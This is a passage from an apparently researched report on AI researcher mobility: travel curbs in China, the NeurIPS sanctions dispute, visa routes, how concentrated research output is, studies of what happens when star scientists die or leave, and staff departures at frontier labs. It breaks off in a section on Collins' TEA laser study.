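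Only press reports describe the other restriction, which requires some AI staff to get permission before each trip abroad. Bloomberg reported it in May 2026, citing unnamed people, in an article that also ran in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Those affected include founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials reportedly choose them individually, based on their importance to the country, and the number chosen is unknown. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission too.

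Order No. 841 can't be the reason for this list, because the approvals started months before it took effect and officials apparently choose people for their importance, not for breaking a rule. Exit bans are also older than the regulation. The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had stopped two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving the country while investigating the company's $2 billion sale to Meta.

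Exit controls may keep current staff in China but make it harder to recruit others. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, joked in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returning to China may now be a one-way journey. Someone who might want to go back to California in five years has more reason to refuse a job in Beijing. Young engineers in China who plan to work abroad also have a reason to leave early, before officials consider them important.

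Li Yaqi, who studies the two countries' AI industries at a Singapore research school, told CNA that famous researchers may still be able to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. The reported approvals in China would have the opposite effect because they apply to the most prominent people. Either way, Li expects the main loss to be tacit knowledge, such as research instincts and ways of running a lab.

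### The NeurIPS sanctions notice

Conferences are one of the places where researchers from the United States and China still meet. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook for its next conference that appeared to bar many Chinese institutions from submitting papers. Baptista of Reuters reported that the earlier rule had covered only those on a US Treasury list often used against militants and drug traffickers. The new handbook linked to a search tool that covers far more organisations, including the technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The law may not have required so broad a ban. According to Caixin Global (2026), the Treasury's sanctions office said in 2004 that ordinary peer review was allowed, but that rewriting or co-authoring a paper with a sanctioned party might not be.

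The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the NeurIPS conference or review for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its recommended list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations.

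NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day and apologised. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The association kept its measures anyway. Academic societies can still judge the papers on their merits, but the measures make a NeurIPS paper worth less to a researcher building a career in China than to one applying for jobs in California.

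A former NeurIPS area chair in China told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit to NeurIPS because they feared a paper there would look politically incorrect. Another researcher couldn't decide whether to submit, partly because his co-authors at other institutions had different priorities. Overall, NeurIPS (2026) still received significantly more proposals for the December workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta than the year before, but the total doesn't show how many came from China.

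If many Chinese authors did stay away, the next count of NeurIPS authors will understate China's share of researchers even though nobody has moved. Joint work had already been declining for years before the dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that AI partnerships between the two countries peaked in 2019.

### Schemes to attract researchers

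Researchers who can't or don't want to work in the United States can also choose a third country, and several governments offer immigration routes that suit them.

| Place | Route | Who qualifies | Job offer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | K visa, introduced in October 2025 | Young foreigners with a science or technology degree, or who teach or do research in those fields | No |
| United Kingdom | Global Talent visa | People whom an approved body, such as the Royal Society, endorses as leaders or likely leaders, and winners of certain prizes | No |
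| Canada | Work permit for US H-1B holders, opened in July 2023 | Anyone with an H-1B, up to 10,000 applications | No |
| European Union | Blue Card, in most member states | Graduates and some experienced IT workers whose job pays above a threshold | Yes |
| Singapore | Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass | People who earn at least S$30,000 a month or have outstanding achievements | Not always |

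A well-paid engineer at a frontier lab might qualify for most of these routes. A new graduate with few publications would find it much easier to qualify for the K visa than for the British or Singaporean routes, and could get the Blue Card only after finding a job.

Canada's permit drew the clearest response, with applications from H-1B holders filling all 10,000 places within two days. But applications don't show how many people moved, and some applicants probably wanted a fallback in case they lost their jobs in the United States. The applicants also came from every occupation that uses the H-1B. The other routes in the table aren't specific to AI either, so even an exact count of visas wouldn't show how many AI researchers had moved.

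Chinese citizens need no visa to go home, so the K visa has no bearing on their return. Local governments offer them money to come back. Mint reports that Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees. Shanghai's Pudong district offers top young scientists up to about $14.7 million in project funding. Another Shanghai district pays living allowances of up to nearly $300,000 through a programme open to people with doctorates who have held senior posts at companies abroad.

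China's Education Ministry counted 535,600 returning students in 2025, 29% more than in 2023. That total covers every subject and level of study and doesn't separate people who returned for a subsidy from those who would have come anyway. The best measure of AI researchers' actual moves to third countries is still the follow-up of 100 people, only three of whom had gone somewhere other than China by 2025. Nearly all of the follow-up period came before the $100,000 H-1B fee, so the number choosing London, Toronto or Singapore could be higher now.

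## How concentrated AI expertise is in a few people

When a researcher moves abroad or cannot get a visa, the effect on progress depends on who they are. If a few people produce most of the progress, losing one of them could matter more than losing a hundred others. Research output is uneven, but how uneven it looks depends on whether you measure papers, citations, pay or judgement.

### Lotka's law and the Pareto formula

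In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who write n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. Later researchers found that the exponent, 2 in Lotka's version, varies between fields. A higher exponent means fewer prolific authors.

The Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth, describes a similar pattern for any quantity. The fraction of people whose output exceeds x falls as 1/x^α, and a lower α means more inequality. As long as α is above 1, the top fraction p of people produces this share of the total:

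**share = p^(1 − 1/α)**

If the lowest output is 1, the cut-off for the top fraction p is p^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution, the average above any cut-off is a fixed multiple of that cut-off, so the top group's average is p^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying by the size of the group, p, gives the formula for its share of total output, p^(1−1/α).

With a Pareto exponent (α) of 1.5, the top 1% of people produce about 22% of the output and the top 10% produce 46%. With an α of 3, those shares are only 5% and 22%. A Lotka exponent is one higher than the matching Pareto exponent, because Lotka counted authors with exactly n papers, while Pareto's formula gives the number of people above a threshold.

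### Papers and citations

Paper counts at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, are less concentrated than Lotka's original law would predict. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in the cycle before ICLR 2027, according to figures in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Lotka's original law, which has an exponent of 2, would put about 3% of authors above 20 papers. If the ICLR counts follow a Lotka curve, its exponent must be at least about 2.8, and the top 1% of authors would have no more than about 13% of the author credits.

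Some other computing conferences look more unequal than ICLR. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is maximum inequality, *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) reports 0.60 to 0.77 at a selection of conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery, while the ICLR curve would give 0.4 or less. Even at the more unequal conferences, the most prolific authors are often professors whose names appear on their students' papers, so a long list of papers may reflect the size of someone's group more than their own output. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all of the growth in computer science papers to a larger number of authors, rather than to prolific ones.

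Shared names can make a field look much more concentrated than it is. *Federated Learning for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a study of a small field that trains AI models across groups of drones, counted authors both by name and by database ID. It found 2,820 authors and a Lotka exponent of 2.33 by name, and 4,095 authors and an exponent of 3.15 by ID. On curves with those exponents, the top 1% of authors would have about 32% of the author credits by name but only 9% by ID. Both percentages are too high because the curves don't limit how many papers one author can have, and the most prolific author had 18. But the gap between them comes from how the study identified people.

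Citations are more concentrated than papers. In *Voices of Her* (2023), a study of AI researchers' profiles, the average researcher had 67 papers and the median researcher 32, a ratio of about two. For citations the average was 2,130 and the median 475, a ratio of 4.5.

Shares from studies of science in general are easier to compare with the Pareto formula. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that 10% of the scientists at universities such as Princeton and Cambridge receive about 65% of the citations, while half receive only 3%. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022) summarises Nielsen and Andersen's finding that the top 1% of authors in several sciences increased their share of citations from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015, and the 2015 figure is close to the α = 1.5 example.

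These shares probably overstate differences in skill. One highly cited paper can greatly increase a researcher's total, and such papers are rare. The 692 papers on AI bias in *Whose fairness?* (2026) have a median of 9 citations and an average of 93.5. A well-connected researcher may also get more citations than an equally good one with fewer connections. Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, examined 17,942 papers from the three main machine learning conferences and linked citations to the authors' positions in the co-author network.

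### Who gets credit for a frontier model

Much of what happens inside frontier labs doesn't show up in papers and citations, but some labs name the people who worked on a model. OpenAI has done this for GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta for LLaMA and Llama 3, DeepSeek for R1, and Google for Gemini 2.5.

| Model report | People named | How the list works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 31 | Ordinary author list, with a section on who did what |
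| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 14 | Ordinary author list |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Over 250 | Alphabetical within areas of work, many with core contributors |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Over 500 | Core contributors and contributors, divided by time spent |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 200 | 18 core contributors, then everyone else |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | Over 3,000 | One very long list |

The lists of contributors grew partly because the projects did, but labs also changed whom they named. "Core contributor" has no standard definition. Meta used it for people who had worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project's duration, so someone who solved a crucial problem in a month would not qualify. The Hoover researchers found that DeepSeek's V3 list includes data labellers and business staff. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 names no individual authors.

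The order of the names is no better as a guide. On the Gemini 2.5 report, the first letters of the first 43 first names spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". The GPT-4 list is more informative because it groups people by task, including "training run babysitting", the kind of work that kept the Marin run going. But it doesn't show how hard each person would be to replace. A list of three thousand names could come from a project where ten people made every important decision or from one where hundreds did.

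### Why high pay need not mean a large difference in skill

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on computing. A researcher whose choices make it 1% more efficient saves the lab $100 million. Another candidate, who would make it 0.9% more efficient, would save $90 million. The two are nearly equally good, but the lab could justify paying the first up to $10 million more. At a university with $1 million of computing, the same difference in skill is worth $1,000.

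Sherwin Rosen described this effect in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Recording lets the best singer reach millions of listeners at little extra cost, and most listeners don't consider several mediocre singers a substitute for one good one. A slightly more talented singer can therefore earn much more money. Computing power in an AI lab is like the singer's audience, because one good decision about training applies to every chip in the run.

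Chief executives are a well-studied example of how small differences in talent can be worth a lot of money. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016%. In their model the top executive still earns several times as much as the 250th, because even a tiny percentage of a huge company's value is a lot of money. AI companies are valuable relative to their number of employees. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* puts the valuation of top AI companies at $14.2 million per employee in late 2025. Much of that value comes from chips, software and hoped-for profits, so it doesn't measure what an average employee produces, but it gives an idea of how much money a good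 decision can affect.

The best-known pay offer went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old University of Washington dropout. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a New York Times report that Meta agreed to pay him $250 million over four years. That is about $62 million a year, roughly 150 times the median pay for a Meta research scientist, which Fortune (2025) puts at around $400,000. Meta also planned about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer*. Deitke would be worth his pay if he made that spending 0.09% more effective than the next-best candidate would have, even if he weren't 150 times as skilled as other researchers.

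The individual figures come from press reports and rivals, and Meta has disputed the largest ones:

- **Ruoming Pang.** Fortune reported a package of over $200 million for Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models.
- **Up to $300 million over four years.** *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* repeats this figure from Wired and adds that a Meta spokesperson called such statements false.
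- **$100 million signing bonuses.** Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Meta was offering these to his staff. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, reported that nobody was really getting one, based on a researcher who had moved and a leaked Meta meeting. They did confirm that Meta was offering packages worth many millions.
- **$1.5 billion for Andrew Tulloch.** Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned this down. Meta called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous".

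The Beijing headhunter's claim about Chinese pay is even weaker, because it comes from a recruiter rather than a documented offer. Some researchers also turn down high pay. The investor Deedy Das told Fortune that several people had rejected Meta and gone to OpenAI or Anthropic instead.

### When several groups make the same discovery

Even a brilliant researcher adds little to progress if somebody else would soon have had the same idea. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that somebody else usually would have. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that more than one scientist had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine.

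In September and October 2022, three machine learning groups published closely related methods for training models that turn random noise into images. The methods were called rectified flow, stochastic interpolants and flow matching. If any one group had given up, progress in the field would have been delayed by only a few weeks.

Frontier labs have also caught up with each other quickly. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, and on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each published a report on training its own. This is weaker evidence than the 2022 example, because o1 had already shown that the approach could work, and knowing that saves a lab from spending months on the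 wrong approach.

OpenAI's early lead with GPT-3 is some evidence that good research direction is rare. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so anyone was free to try building a very large one. OpenAI did so in 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. By the end of 2021, Google DeepMind (then DeepMind), AI21 Labs and Naver had all trained models of similar or greater size. OpenAI's choice therefore put it roughly a year ahead, and the others might have taken longer without its example. However, few organisations in 2020 had the money for such a model and were willing to spend it, so OpenAI's lead may have come partly from its budget rather than its judgement.

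Lists of simultaneous discoveries are biased too, because they can't include good ideas that nobody has had yet. Merton also still thought exceptional scientists were important, despite his evidence. He counted at least 32 discoveries that the physicist Lord Kelvin and others made independently, and it took about 30 other scientists together to match Kelvin's results. On this view, a scientist who makes many discoveries is hard to replace, even though others could have made each one.

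### How much research direction varies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to quantify the differences between researchers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats research direction, which it calls "research taste", as a separate skill from coding. The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a lab can run experiments, so a researcher with twice the median taste gets twice as much progress from the same experiments.

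The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. These settings imply surprisingly little concentration. The top 1% of researchers would have only about 3% of total taste and the top 10% about 20%, which is slightly more equal than the Pareto example with α = 3.

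How much the best person matters depends on how a lab makes decisions. The model averages everyone's taste, so losing the best person in a lab of 1,000 would lower that average by about 0.25%. If the best researcher instead set the direction for everybody, and the second best took over after they left, progress would slow by about 9%. Real labs are between these extremes because research leads influence many people's experiments but don't choose all of them.

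There is little evidence on how much AI researchers differ in ability. For an earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best person there and one where everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was that the first would do research 6.25 times as fast as the second. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed it would be four times as fast. They then estimated that raising a company's actual staff to the level of its best person would make its research about 2.5 times as fast, with a range from 1.25 to 5.

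Nobody has seen a company like either of these, and eight friends of the forecasters are not a representative sample. The question also covered general ability, including engineering, so the answers can't show how much of the difference comes from research direction. A later survey roughly supported the lognormal shape, but it had only 12 responses. The AI Futures Project describes many of its model's settings as intuitive guesses.

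*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, doesn't treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills, so it offers no independent check on how much taste varies.

A more direct approach is to test whether experts agree on what good research direction looks like. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by AI models. At first, their judgements matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the judges discussed their differences in pairs and Anthropic kept only the comparisons they felt strongly about. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

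Experts share some standards, but they often disagree when the choice isn't obvious. The researcher with the best judgement might be the one who disagrees with everyone else and turns out to be right. The test can't identify that person because it compares opinions with each other, not with experimental results. Labs face the same problem when they hire. They have to judge candidates largely by past successes, and a researcher who has made two or three good bets may have been skilled, lucky or both.

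## What is lost when a leading researcher leaves

Comparing a lab's progress before and after a researcher leaves is an unreliable way to measure how much they mattered, because people usually leave for a reason. Some leave because a project is failing, and the lab would have struggled even if they had stayed. Others leave after finishing something big, so the lab's results look good for months afterwards. Labs also try hardest to keep the people they need most, so the ones who leave may be the ones they can best spare.

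Sudden deaths avoid most of these problems, because a heart attack is about as likely when a researcher's work is going well as when it is going badly. The Nazi dismissals of 1933 are useful for a similar reason, since the government chose whom to dismiss mainly by ancestry and politics, not by research quality.

Studies of researchers' deaths probably overstate what a lab loses when someone moves to a competitor. A sudden death leaves no time to hand over work, and the whole world loses the researcher, not just one lab. Someone who resigns can train a successor and perhaps answer questions later.

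### Collaborators of scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the field, chosen by funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still doing research. On average, each had written papers with 47 other medical school faculty members. The paper matches nearly all of these coauthors with someone who had a similar record and had worked with an elite scientist who didn't die.

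After the death, the coauthors' output, weighted toward papers in frequently cited journals, fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. It still fell by 5.3% when papers written with the star were excluded, so the missing joint papers explain only part of the decline. The loss became statistically clear after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering.

A star might help coauthors by supplying ideas or by getting them grants and introductions. The evidence mostly suggests that ideas matter more. Coauthors did not lose more when the star had sat on government grant panels or received exceptionally large grants. But the estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and 6.5% for the rest. Coauthors of the most cited stars also seem to have lost more, though that difference could be due to chance. The economists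 call their evidence for ideas circumstantial because they couldn't test, for example, whether stars had influenced journal editors.

If all 47 coauthors were equally productive, an 8.2% loss for each would add up to the output of about four people. Only about 12% of coauthors worked at the star's own institution, and they lost no more than the others. The institution therefore lost the star's work plus about half a person's output from these coauthors, while other universities bore most of the loss in coauthors' output. The institution may also have helped the surviving coauthors, for instance by giving them the star's laboratory space. A frontier lab keeps much of its research private, so most of a star's close collaborators are likely to be colleagues, and the lab would bear far more of this loss itself.

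### Outsiders who enter the field

Coauthors are most likely to suffer when a star dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied whole subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) to find out what happens to everyone else. They used a larger group of 452 stars, of whom 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the five years before the death, they collected other articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. They then compared the resulting 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive.

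After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the estimated overall effect was a 5.2% rise, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The additional papers were more likely than usual to be highly cited. They addressed the subfield's main topics but drew on newer research and on work from outside the subfield, and few built on the star's papers. Most came from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive.

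The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. Only three of the 452 stars sat on the main government grant panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. Outsiders entered mainly where the star had been especially eminent, which suggests that they had been reluctant to compete with the star. Weak evidence also suggests that fewer entered where the remaining researchers formed a close group.

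The field gained new approaches after a star died, and the star's presence may have delayed them. These results don't show that science as a whole produced more, because the counts leave out the star's own papers and the outsiders would probably have worked on something else if the star had lived.

It's doubtful whether AI would gain in the same way. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where a few large teams do most of the research. A life scientist can enter a new subfield with a small laboratory and a grant, but someone with a new idea for training frontier models needs a lot of compute. The nearest equivalent might happen inside a lab, where a research leader's departure frees compute for colleagues whose proposals had been passed over, but none of these studies tests that.

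### Inventors and their teams

The effects extend beyond stars. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied ordinary patent inventors, most of whom were probably more like a lab's engineers than a famous professor. They linked US patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. Then they compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the matches.

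Eight years after the death, the surviving partners were earning about 4% less, or roughly $7,000 a year, than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. Both losses grew gradually, so a few months of disruption to unfinished projects can't fully explain them.

Jaravel and colleagues also checked coworkers who had never patented with the inventor who died. If the death had damaged the company, these coworkers should have suffered too. The economists looked at firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where such damage should be easiest to see, and ruled it out as the main explanation. The loss was concentrated among people who had worked closely with the inventor, and most of it came from inventions they would have made together.

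A partnership could be valuable because two people suit each other from the beginning or because they learn to work together over several projects. The data fit the second explanation much better. So hiring an equally skilled successor doesn't immediately make up for the loss, since the new person and the team still have to learn to work together.

Having to learn this again also gives teams a reason to stay together when they change employers. Jaravel and colleagues studied teams that had applied for a patent in 2002, looking at other patents their members had applied for between 1997 and 2007. About 30% of these included at least one other member of the same team. Among those with a different owner, usually a different employer, the share was still 22%.

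### Dismissals from German universities

The Nazi dismissals removed several scientists at once from some departments. According to Times Higher Education, about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, including some of the most eminent.

The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to study the colleagues who stayed, the doctoral students, and the departments. *Peer effects in science* covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and finds no evidence that losing good colleagues made those who stayed in the same department less productive. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to a 2011 version of the research cited by Jaravel and colleagues.

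Students lost more than colleagues did. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compared mathematics students whose departments lost professors in the dismissals with students elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and 16 points more likely to have their work cited at all. The dismissals took this advantage away, and students of highly cited professors suffered most.

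When an AI professor moves to a company, her university's doctoral students lose an adviser, and her new employer may not train anyone in her place. Her departure can therefore reduce the number of good researchers years later, even if she does more research at the company because she has more compute.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing people and losing equipment, using the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany and the bombing of universities during the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

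If the remaining colleagues were as productive as before, departments probably produced less for so long because they lost the papers their dismissed scientists would have written and couldn't find equally good replacements. Many universities were hiring at the same time, and some of the best candidates had been dismissed too.

The comparison between people and buildings is a poor guide to AI. A mathematician in 1935 could work almost anywhere, and even a chemist's equipment was cheap compared with a modern data centre. A lab that lost a tenth of its chips would have to cancel experiments immediately. But it could buy more chips, so the difference in how quickly departments recovered may apply to AI better than the difference in how much they lost.

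### OpenAI after the 2024 departures

No such studies exist for frontier labs. There are only individual cases, and nobody can know how the same lab would have done if its staff hadn't changed.

| Lab | Change in staff | Main model before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, John Schulman in August and Mira Murati in September | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 (December 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025) |
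| Google | Noam Shazeer returned in August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 (February 2024) | Gemini 2.0 (December 2024), Gemini 2.5 (March 2025) |
| Meta | Recruited for a new superintelligence lab from mid-2025 | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |

OpenAI lost three of its most senior technical people in less than five months. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist. Schulman, another co-founder, led the work that turns a newly trained model into a usable assistant, and Murati was chief technology officer. OpenAI still set new records, both that year and afterward, on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

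The departures didn't cripple OpenAI, but they could still have slowed it down. In the first worked example, losing a researcher who made her lab 10% faster and took six months to replace delayed the lab by about eighteen days. Important models come out months apart, so a delay of eighteen days, or even two months, wouldn't be visible in a list of release dates. OpenAI might also have set the same records earlier, or set higher ones, if all three had stayed.

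The first model after the departures is also a poor test, because much of the work on it came before them. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, almost two weeks before Murati announced she was leaving. In its credits for o1, OpenAI lists Sutskever among the "foundational contributors" and Murati among the executives. GPT-5 is a better test because it came out almost a year after Murati left, but by then OpenAI had also raised billions of dollars and had far more compute.

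OpenAI had experienced people ready to take over. Jakub Pachocki, who had worked there since 2017, became chief scientist on the day the company announced Sutskever's departure. A start-up with one expert in each area couldn't have done that. But when scientists died, the loss to their coauthors took three or four years to become clear, and the 2024 departures happened only a little over two years ago. AI research moves faster than biology, so any effect might appear sooner, but it's too early to say that OpenAI lost nothing.

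### Recruiting at Google and Meta

Noam Shazeer and seven others wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. All eight had left Google by the end of 2023. Shazeer left in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer, his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of their colleagues. Shazeer became one of the technical leads of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

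Gemini then improved quickly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, it went to the top of LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote on models' answers. Shazeer can't be given sole credit, because the report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people. Google also designs its own AI chips and had merged its two main AI research groups in 2023, so Gemini would probably have improved without him. The amount Google was willing to pay shows only what it expected from the deal.

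The effect on Character.AI, a small company, is easier to see than the effect on OpenAI, which carried on with its research. After losing both founders and roughly a fifth of its staff, Character.AI stopped trying to build its own large models from scratch and relied more on open ones. The departures may have forced this decision, but so may the cost of training, which the company's new head described as too high.

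Meta tried to build a leading team quickly. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. In June it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its new superintelligence lab. Meta then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple, using the pay offers described earlier.

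Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new lab, came out about nine months after the lab opened. That is roughly how long a very rich company needs to assemble a team and train a model, though the team also drew on Meta's existing staff and software. The timing doesn't show how much the recruits contributed. A model released a year after Llama 4 would almost certainly have been better even if Meta had hired nobody, because published methods had improved and Meta had been spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

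If people get better at working together over several projects, as the patent inventors did, a group of leading researchers from different companies should be less productive at first than their individual records suggest. At least two of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks, too soon to have built up that experience with their new colleagues.

Most of Meta's recruits had already been doing similar work elsewhere, so the world probably gained much less from their moves than Meta did.

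### How often researchers leave

The investment firm SignalFire found in its 2025 report on technology workers that Anthropic still employed 80% of its recruits two years after they joined, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, OpenAI was losing about 18% of its recruits a year and Anthropic about 11%. These figures predate Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025, cover all kinds of staff and don't distinguish people who were dismissed from people hired by a rival.

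By comparison, US institutions lost only about 2.3% a year of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed. The groups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that labs lose researchers to each other far more often than the US loses them to other countries.

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than in the opposite direction. This may be partly because OpenAI was larger and had more people who could leave.

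When a contract delays a researcher's move between labs, both labs and the rest of the field can lose that person's work in the meantime. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had stopped some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, while continuing to pay them. California courts generally won't enforce noncompete agreements, which makes it easier for researchers there to change labs.

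### Teams that leave together

*Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, studies American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who had relied on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, but those who moved to a new company together became more productive.

AI researchers often move in groups. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich, left in late 2024 to set up OpenAI's office there, and went to Meta together in mid-2025. Each time, the employer they left lost the people who might have covered for any one of them, and the next employer got a team that already knew how to work together.

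The most important group departure so far came in late 2020 and early 2021, when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. The group included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but the departure had created one of its strongest competitors. That may have mattered more to OpenAI in the end than the loss of staff. The split also gave the field another well-funded lab, so total research may well have increased.

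Murati followed the same path when she founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with Schulman and other former OpenAI staff. Her company then lost people too. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder who had reportedly refused a huge offer from Meta, joined Meta in October 2025. In January 2026, two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with their colleague Sam Schoenholz.

Six of the 12 founders of Elon Musk's xAI had left by February 2026. They left over about two years, so the company had time to replace some of them before the next one left. People who leave a young lab are harder to replace than those who leave an established one, because fewer colleagues know why the founders built its systems the way they did.

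## How far records and shared practice replace individual know-how

A young lab would lose less when a founder left if somebody had written down how its systems work and why. Sociologists have studied how much of a difficult technique people can learn from documents, and their best-known cases are a laser and the atomic bomb.

### Building a laser from published papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which sends very short electrical pulses through carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. The laser cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build one, and at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

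Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one. Of the 12 transfers of know-how he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period.

Visits often failed too, because the people who had built a laser didn't fully understand why it worked. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. Scientists also worried about making the electrodes precisely, which didn't matter. One laboratory received equations for their curved shape, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and never managed to make them. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape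 and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

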